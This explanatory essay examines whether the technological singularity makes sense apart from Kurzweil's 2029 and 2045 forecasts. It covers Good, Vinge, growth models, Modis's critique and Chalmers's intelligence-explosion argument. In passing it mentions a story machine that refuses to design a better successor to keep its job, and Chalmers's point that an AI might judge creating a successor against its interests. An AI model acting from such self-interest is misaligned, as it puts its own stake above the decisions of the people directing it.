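# Is the technological singularity a coherent idea apart from Ray Kurzweil's dates?

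## Where the word came from and what is being asked

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by either accelerating technology or greater-than-human intelligence. Writers disagree about what would break. Most people know the idea through the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects artificial intelligence (AI) to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045. These forecasts are so familiar that many readers take them for the idea itself. Both the word and the idea predate his forecasts, and several of the people who shaped them gave other dates or none.

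### The word before Kurzweil

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations predict infinite density.

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and electronic computing who died in 1957. *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their known form. Ulam paraphrased the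 conversation in a single sentence, which gives no date for the singularity and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

The idea that progress speeds up towards some limit goes back further. *Making AI Inevitable* (Mark Fisher and John Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. So a dated version existed decades before Kurzweil was born, and its date has passed.

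The British mathematician Irving John Good added intelligent machines to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow because designing machines is one of those activities. He did not call this a singularity. Seven sections later, among conclusions he described as mainly his own opinions, he forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

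Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge wrote there that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was worried partly as a novelist, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war along the way if its world was to stay intelligible. Fisher and Severini point out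 that in 1983 Vinge was surer of the event than of the process behind it, which he thought nobody could yet predict and which he considered unimportant.

Ten years later Vinge gave a fuller statement at a NASA-sponsored symposium, published as *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge tied his prediction to specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Later in the paper he allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all".

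Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, so by 1993 the word "singularity" already covered two ideas. From Ulam's sentence, Vinge took von Neumann to be still thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

### Kurzweil's books

Kurzweil was known for his work on reading machines and speech recognition before he became known as a forecaster. Publishers Weekly reported that his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, rested on a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves exponentially. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews wrote that this would lead to machines with human memory and intelligence in about twenty years. Discussing the book with The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil said that by 2029 it would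 be possible to scan a person's brain in every relevant detail and re-create its processes in a computer.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil adopted Vinge's word and set a date of 2045, which he derived from the growth of computing power. One section of the book is headed "Setting a Date for the Singularity". The book was a bestseller, and readers who had never seen Vinge's essay met the idea, the evidence for it and the date together.

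The publisher of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel credits his 1999 and 2005 books with inspiring several major films, hundreds of books and thousands of articles. Jacket copy may exaggerate, but independent evidence also shows how closely the public came to link the idea with Kurzweil. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an April 2011 passage from *The New Yorker* that defines the singularity simply as Kurzweil's term for the moment when AI becomes as strong as humankind or stronger. The passage omits Vinge, as well as Kurzweil's own distinction between human-level AI, which he predicts for 2029, and a much larger change sixteen years later.

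The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the date of "around 2045" and says progress is on schedule. Kurzweil now describes the singularity as a fairly specific event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, thereby merging with AI and multiplying their computing power millions of times.

Nobody in this line before Kurzweil used his dates, though Adams, Good and Vinge each gave one of their own. Vinge quoted Good's argument at length and agreed that it captured the essence of the runaway, but he put the event up to thirty years later than Good had. Since two people can share the argument and differ by a generation on its timing, no particular year is part of what the argument means.

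### Three versions

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg complains that the term has acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings", and finds three major groups among them.

In the version called accelerating change, technology as a whole grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this version. The singularity here comes from the general pace of progress, and no single invention is decisive.

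Good's version of the singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines repeatedly design more intelligent machines until the result is superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human. It requires a first machine that can design machines well enough, but no smooth trend beforehand.

The prediction horizon is a point past which people today cannot foresee the future, either because change is too rapid or because minds greater than theirs are directing it. The standard image is Vinge's black hole. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he explained the name "singularity" by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

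### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Sandberg also reports that people dismiss the singularity as unphysical because they assume something in it must become infinite. Even in a mathematical model, that happens only with some growth curves.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and at first grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously. One grows exponentially, so its percentage rate never changes. After t years it equals e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718. The other grows hyperbolically, so its percentage rate rises in proportion to its size. It grows at 20% a year when it reaches 2 and at 100% a year when it reaches 10. After t years it equals 1/(1 − 0.1t).

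After two years the exponential quantity is at 1.22 and the hyperbolic one at 1.25, and an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell them apart. After ten years the exponential quantity has reached about 2.7, while the hyperbolic one is infinite because its formula divides by zero.

A third curve that matters in this debate is double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. The quantity soon far exceeds an ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. The table also includes one whose rate starts at the same 10% and grows at 10% a year.

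| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | no meaningful value |

A hyperbolic formula's finite-time singularity is the date at which it reaches infinity, in this case the end of year ten. For year twenty the formula gives −1, which is impossible for a population or a stock of knowledge. Using the formula does not require believing that a real quantity would follow the curve to infinity. Sandberg holds that such a model can fit present growth well and still fail near the critical date, because factors it leaves out take over. On that reading, the infinity means that growth must change its character before that date.

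A single equation, which Sandberg takes from the economics of growth, covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X might be the stock of knowledge, g sets the pace, and the exponent φ, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Above 1 it is hyperbolic, and below 1 it is slower than exponential. The hyperbolic quantity in the example has φ = 2. If φ is only slightly above 1, X still reaches infinity but takes longer. With φ = 1.1 and the same starting point, it takes a hundred years instead of ten.

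Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes exponential and double exponential growth. Sandberg quotes an early formulation in which Kurzweil speaks of "a second level of exponential growth", where the rate of growth also grows exponentially. Neither curve reaches infinity in finite time, and Kurzweil accepts this. He calls the word "singularity" a metaphor, and says he uses it because people at their current level of intelligence cannot comprehend so radical a shift. That reason sounds more like the prediction horizon than like accelerating change. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, but no point on an exponential curve stands out, so anyone who wants a date from one, including Kurzweil, has to choose a threshold.

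### Four questions

Arguments about the singularity tend to mix four questions: whether the idea has a definite meaning, whether it is true, when the event would happen, and whether anyone can answer the first two without answering the third.

If the word had a definite meaning, two people who had watched the same events could agree on whether a singularity had taken place. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity only "in the foothills". All three know the same technology, so at least part of their disagreement must come from what they take the word to require. Kurzweil's 2024 book defines the singularity as the merging of human brains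 with computers in the cloud, which has plainly not happened. If the singularity is defined by the pace of technical change instead, one could argue that it has arrived.

A clear prediction can still be false, and Vinge described how this one might be. He wrote that if the critics of machine intelligence were right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". In 2007 he gave a talk on what happens if the singularity does not occur.

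Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed. But a forecaster can be right about an event and wrong about its year, so the failure alone doesn't settle whether his argument was sound.

There is reason to doubt that the idea of a singularity can be meaningful or true without a date. If someone predicts a singularity "one day", with no other condition attached, no amount of waiting could refute the prediction. A date fixes this, which counts in Kurzweil's favour whether or not 2045 is a sensible choice. But a prediction might also be refutable without a date. A geologist can argue from measured strain in the rock that a fault will slip again, without naming the year, and the argument can be refuted by showing that the strain is not there. A singularity prediction could similarly rest on some measurable part of the mechanism, such as the value of φ when machines do the research. It could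 also set a time limit that starts from an event, for example superintelligence within ten years of the first human-level AI. Kurzweil does neither, because he believes the trend in computing is regular enough to predict the year.

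## Kurzweil's view: the date follows from a law of growth

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that nobody can reliably predict individual inventions. In 2005 he gave the example of three competing wireless standards, without predicting which would win. He claims only that the combined power of information technology is predictable. He compares it to a gas, in which the path of one molecule is practically impossible to predict but the laws of thermodynamics describe the whole very reliably. If information technology as a whole grows that regularly, anyone can extend the curve to find the year it will reach a given level.

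Physicists can explain the regularity of a gas by how its molecules behave, but Kurzweil infers the regular growth of technology from the historical record. He needs a reason to expect that growth to continue, and he offers the law of accelerating returns.

### The law and the chain of S-curves

Kurzweil set out the law in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Engineers use each generation of tools, including computers, to build a better one, so progress speeds up. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on it, which makes the rate of growth itself increase. Kurzweil applies the law to every evolutionary process, including biological evolution, but he bases the date of 2045 on computing.

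Exponential growth usually runs out, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this objection for any single method of building computers, which he calls a paradigm. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then turn to a new method and growth resumes. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, which together trace an exponential.

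As evidence, Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His plot curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

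He could also point to a practical success, the sequencing of the human genome. When the project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed. But sequencing sped up exponentially, and the project, planned for fifteen years, finished slightly early.

Engineers have replaced the dominant method of computing four times, which is good evidence that growth doesn't depend on any one method, but weaker evidence that they will always find another in time.

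### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he reports that four methods, based on working simulations of brain regions, gave between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. He used the highest figure in order to be cautious. At that rate, the brains of ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, would together perform 10^26 calculations per second.

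The research project AI Impacts has pieced together the rest of the argument from the 2005 book, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015):

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation when Kurzweil wrote, and by 2030 it will spend about $1 trillion. That is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. A billion times 10^17 is 10^26, so the computers built in a single year of the early 2030s will match all living human brains.
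4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. The events of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity. Those of the mid-2040s will, and Kurzweil sets the date at 2045.

These steps concern only hardware. Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expects software to arrive in time because knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially. In 2005 he reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts replies that this shows software improving fast in some sense, but doesn't measure the improvement in years or compare it with hardware. Its smaller objection is that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one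 year with all the brains in existence, though this matters little if computers last only a few years.

The history of neural networks gives Kurzweil some support on software, because a key idea came decades before the hardware that made it practical. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls asking the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 about a network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt proposed adding more layers. Networks with many layers became practical only in the mid-2010s, when a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing power as in 1969.

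### The equations in the appendix

The 2005 book has a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In it, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the c's are constants. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

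This is ordinary exponential growth, the case where the returns parameter φ equals 1. To match the upward bend in his data, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV, so W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The result is double exponential growth, an exponential inside an exponential. The inner exponential comes entirely from the assumption about spending. If spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

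Kurzweil then considers the hyperbolic case, dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, and notes that even when a is 2, W becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a true mathematical singularity. He rejects this case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. The second reason is better, since Sandberg's point about hyperbolic models already answers the first.

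However, Kurzweil also says in the appendix that it is conservative to assume computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge instead, his first pair of equations would give hyperbolic growth.

Kurzweil chose a double exponential, so the mathematics cannot supply a date for the singularity. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in an essay for The Technium, his online book in progress, that the moment of take-off on an exponential curve will always appear to be "just about now". In reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

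He added that the same rate of growth can have different effects at different points on the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the internet went through the same three doublings from 10 million nodes, and the effect on society was far greater. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that quantity can matter even on a smooth curve, but Kurzweil then has to identify the level at which it starts to matter.

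### The threshold

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, with S as the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In the appendix he uses it to predict that $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain (10^16) around 2023 and that of all human brains (10^26) around 2049. That ten-billion-fold increase over 26 years is a tenfold rise every 2.6 years on average, so a threshold a thousand times lower moves the date about eight years earlier.

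The table applies the formula to several possible thresholds, assuming that the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing.

| Computing power built each year, compared with all human brains | Calculations per second needed per $1,000 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10^17 | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10^20 | 2034 |
| A million times | 10^23 | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10^26 | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10^29 | 2055 |

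The gaps shrink because the curve steepens. The years also differ from those in the book's main text, where Kurzweil puts equality in the early 2030s and the billionfold level in the mid-2040s. The formula would give a billionfold in 2045 only if the world spent about $40 trillion a year on computing. The formula alone therefore does not produce the date, which is a rounded judgement that draws on the curve.

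Kurzweil treats this tolerance of error as a strength. In 2001 he wrote that even if his estimate of the brain were wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would shift by relatively few years. His estimate then was 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, twice the later one, yet the essay gives the same years, 2023 and 2049. In the appendix he grants that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his working figure, which on his curve would delay the date by about eight years. The choice of threshold also matters somewhat less for the same reason. Someone who finds a billion arbitrary and prefers a million still gets a date in the 2040s.

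AI Impacts raises the harder question of why it would not already be a profound and disruptive transformation if machines built in a single year of the early 2030s could match the whole of humanity. Kurzweil presents the billionfold level as the point at which the singularity occurs, and his only stated reason is that the earlier expansion is not profound enough. A billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. On his formula, that level comes 23 years after machines equal humanity, so a reader who accepts every trend in the book could still put the singularity anywhere in that range.

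### Computing power since 2005

The hardware trend has continued, but more slowly than the appendix projected. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that this measure doubles about every sixteen months. His 2005 formula implies a rise of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023. It reaches 11,200 times in 2019, so by his own figures the hardware was about four years behind the projection.

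The shape of Kurzweil's growth curve has also changed. He told Science Friday in 2024 that the record is "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", with the same proportional gain every year for 81 years. This is ordinary exponential growth, whereas the line should bend upwards according to the appendix. Kurzweil still uses the line to date the singularity. The NZ Herald reported in a 2024 profile that he held up a printed graph of it and said it showed why the singularity was only twenty years away.

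More recent growth is slower again. The research group Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Kurzweil's 2005 formula gives a doubling about every eleven months for the same period.

Kurzweil plots the best machine available at each date, while Epoch AI averages over all AI chips sold, weighted by spending. Nvidia's expensive chips dominate that average, and three years is a short period. Even so, the difference in growth rates matters for a date two decades away. Under the 2005 formula, going from 10^16 to 10^26 calculations per second per $1,000 takes 26 years. It takes 44 years if the figure doubles every sixteen months, and about 57 at Epoch AI's rate.

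Slower growth also makes the date more sensitive to the threshold. At Epoch AI's rate, a thousandfold change in the threshold moves the date by about seventeen years instead of eight, and the gap between the dates for equality and for a billionfold grows from 23 years to about 51. Kurzweil's best defence against the charge that his threshold is arbitrary relies on faster growth than these figures show.

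Kurzweil can answer that hardware is only part of the gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch AI's data, comes with the same caution that better software often brings large speed-ups without any change in the chips. The chart also leaves out running costs such as electricity and cooling. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, he calculates the overall gain as hardware multiplied by software. If software improves fast enough, effective computing power could keep up with the 2005 curve or pass it. But he derived 2045 from calculations per second per dollar, and a forecast that also counts software would need a new calculation with its own threshold.

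### Modis and the larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, has a more basic objection. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he argues that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Natural growth, on his account, proceeds at a rate proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. If M is the final ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness, the quantity follows the logistic curve:

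X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

While X is small compared with the ceiling M, this is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15% once X reaches about 13% of M, and after that they should be easy to tell apart. The total output of American oil wells fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it.

Modis acknowledges that Kurzweil's theory includes S-curves, but argues that a chain of small S-curves is itself part of a larger one, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, and Italy built its railways in three. In each case the waves together formed one large S-curve. Modis would expect the succession of computing paradigms to level off in the same way.

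Awkwardly for Kurzweil, an early graph in his book uses data that Modis collected. Modis gathered 302 dates of major turning points since the Big Bang and grouped them into 28 milestones, which crowd together towards the present. He found that both an exponential and an S-curve fit the milestones. The exponential put the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018 and reached infinite change soon after 2022, while the S-curve put the next one in 2033. He also suggests that the crowding may be an illusion, since people remember more events from recent times and rate them as more important.

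In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil accuses Modis of attacking a theory that Kurzweil does not hold. He points out that economic output, road deaths, AIDS cases and nuclear power, which are among Modis's other examples, are not information technologies. Kurzweil's law concerns calculations per second per constant dollar, not the number of transistors on a chip or the number of internet users, which must stop growing when everyone is online. In 2012 he wrote that growth in this measure was speeding up. He also cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to that speedup, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000.

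This answers most of Modis's examples, but it does not fully answer the argument about the larger curve, which Kurzweil calls irrelevant. He accepts that there is a final ceiling, set by the matter and energy that computation needs, and estimates that "trillions fold improvement" remains before computing reaches that ceiling. His 2005 formula requires a more than 20-trillion-fold gain between 2012 and 2049. If the ceiling were only a few trillion times above the 2012 level, growth would stop before reaching the billionfold threshold.

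Modis cannot say where the ceiling is, because the early part of an S-curve contains little information about its top. When he fitted an S-curve to 2,000 years of population figures, he put the uncertainty in the ceiling at up to 75% in either direction. His argument gives good reason to expect computing to level off at some point, but does not show that it will do so before 2045.

In a short comment added to the same chapter, Vinge asks what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach it. If that level lies below the ceiling, Modis could be right about every S-curve and superhuman intelligence could still arrive.

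### What 2029 and 2045 now mean

Kurzweil has kept both dates but changed what he expects to happen on them. In 2005 he wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. In IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), he says that humanity and its machines together will have expanded their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Galeon and Reedy (2017) quote him saying that humans will multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

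Kurzweil's figure for the increase then fell. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, before the 2024 book came out, he spoke of "many millions fold". The book predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, but its cover copy gives the figure as "a millionfold". Kurzweil himself used the millionfold figure in October 2025, as MIT News reported in *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of a January 2026 podcast interview, gives the increase as a thousandfold.

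These quantities are not strictly comparable, but the differences are large. Under the 2005 formula, yearly production reaches a thousand times human capacity in 2034 and a million times in 2042. If only the threshold had changed, the date should have moved earlier.

Slower growth could explain why it has not. Between 2005 and 2045, a quantity that doubles every year doubles 40 times, and one that doubles every sixteen months doubles 30 times. The second ends up about a thousand times smaller, which is also the ratio between a billionfold and a millionfold increase. Kurzweil may not have reasoned this way. If he did, he kept the year and reduced the size of the event, whereas a forecaster with a fixed threshold would have moved the year.

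His general definitions have varied too. In 2001 he defined the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. The 2005 book calls it a period in which human life will be "irreversibly transformed", which *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes as vaguer than earlier writers' definition, the arrival of machine superintelligence. In the 2012 reply to Modis, a "primary definition" was a time when people substantially enhance their intellects by merging with technology. Rapid change could happen without a merger, or a merger without a billionfold gain, so the three definitions could give three different dates.

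Kurzweil has also changed what he expects for 2029. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he says that researchers will have finished reverse-engineering the human brain by then. More often he has predicted that a machine will pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. In the January 2026 interview he set a higher standard for human-level AI, requiring expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them. He said passing a Turing test shows only that a machine matches an ordinary person. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying in the same interview, "I still predict 2029", though he thought 2027 or 2028 possible. He expected AI in 2026 to do many things reminiscent of general intelligence without convincing people.

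Kurzweil said in 2024 that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but that he was sticking with 2045 for the singularity. In his 2005 account, machines that reach human level gain access to their own design and improve it in ever faster cycles. If those cycles bring about the singularity, reaching human level early should bring the singularity forward too. But the calculation behind 2045 uses only the price of computing, the world's spending on it and the capacity of human brains, so the year in which machines reach human level does not affect the result.

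## The intelligence explosion as a claim without a calendar date

Kurzweil's calculation gives a calendar year, but an intelligence explosion starts whenever human-level machines arrive, and later events are timed from that point. Someone can therefore defend the idea without predicting a year.

### Good's argument

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at everything, including design, so it could design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion.

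Good doesn't explain why the new machines would be better than the machine that designed them, rather than just better than anything people could design. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies this step in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at design can make something more intelligent than the best machine people could make. People made the first such machine, so it is no more intelligent than the best machine they could make. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, and Chalmers applies similar reasoning to each successor.

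Good considered whether the process might stop because a machine refused to design a better one, as in a science fiction story where the machine did not want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, Good thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

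Good's argument doesn't depend on any date, including his own forecast for the twentieth century. But he also doesn't specify how long each step would take. If each machine took a thousand years to design the next, the process would fit his two sentences, but few people would call it an explosion.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an explosion of Good's kind, whether or not anything in it becomes infinite. He distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

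1. Barring defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, barring defeaters.

Chalmers writes that precise values for the time phrases are "not too important", but he stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". Uziel Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, gives "soon after" as decades or years, and the premises fit together equally well on that reading.

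Chalmers does not base his timescale of centuries on a trend, and he considers hardware trends a poor guide because he thinks the history of AI shows that the main bottleneck is software. Kurzweil's estimate also relies on emulating a whole human brain, and Chalmers's sense is that most neuroscientists find such estimates too optimistic. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He rejects much of the reasoning behind Kurzweil's timetable but still concludes that people should take the singularity "very seriously".

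His main support for the first premise is that the brain is a machine. If people can simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result will be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether the simulation would be conscious. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. This second argument is weakened by the fact that intelligent observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere.

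The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if they reach human-level AI by writing one, they should soon surpass it. Chalmers calls such a method extendible. Having children is not an extendible way to produce intelligence, and neither is emulating brains, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But he expects that emulated brains running on fast hardware would help researchers find an extendible method.

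For the third premise, Chalmers turns Good's argument into a chain. If each machine can create a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a 10% gain each time, and superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, he restates the chain using any ability that helps a system build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming.

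The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21% beyond their starting point. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects small differences in design ability to matter a great deal. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer when an average person of his time would have designed nothing of importance.

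That comparison is suggestive, but it covers one step rather than a chain of 49. Critics have since called such growth assumptions too ambitious. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that his arguments may depend largely on the thesis and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, until there is a "teaching explosion". One plausible reason this doesn't happen is that the capacity of pupils' brains limits what any teacher can achieve. A defender of Good has to show that machine design doesn't meet a similar limit soon after reaching the human level.

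Chalmers's step-by-step version of the third premise leaves out the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds a premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Without faster hardware, the 49 generations in the example would take 98 years at two years each, which is too long to count as "within decades". If the machines worked ten times as fast, the same 49 generations would take just under ten years.

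### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, as when governments ban the research or researchers lose interest. The machine in Good's science fiction story would be a motivational defeater.

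Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Humans might decide against building AI+, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a successor is not in its interests. He once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government would try to prevent such machines. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

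Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it prevents systems from using a capacity they already have, so his conclusion amounts to more than saying that superintelligence will come unless something stops it. If human-level machines had ample resources, wanted to design better machines and still failed, the cause would not be a defeater, and one of his premises would be false. The distinction is not perfectly sharp because, as Chalmers admits, a shortage of resources might prevent a system from using its capacity, or might mean that it never had the capacity.

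### Onset and duration

The second and third premises are conditional. They concern what happens once machines reach a certain level, so someone who expects human-level AI in a thousand years, or never, can accept both. This lets us separate the onset of an intelligence explosion, when it begins, from its duration, the time from then until superintelligence.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a current claim of this form in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider what would follow if AI systems took over all AI research and development. If the returns to research effort stayed at the levels estimated from past data, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of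 progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

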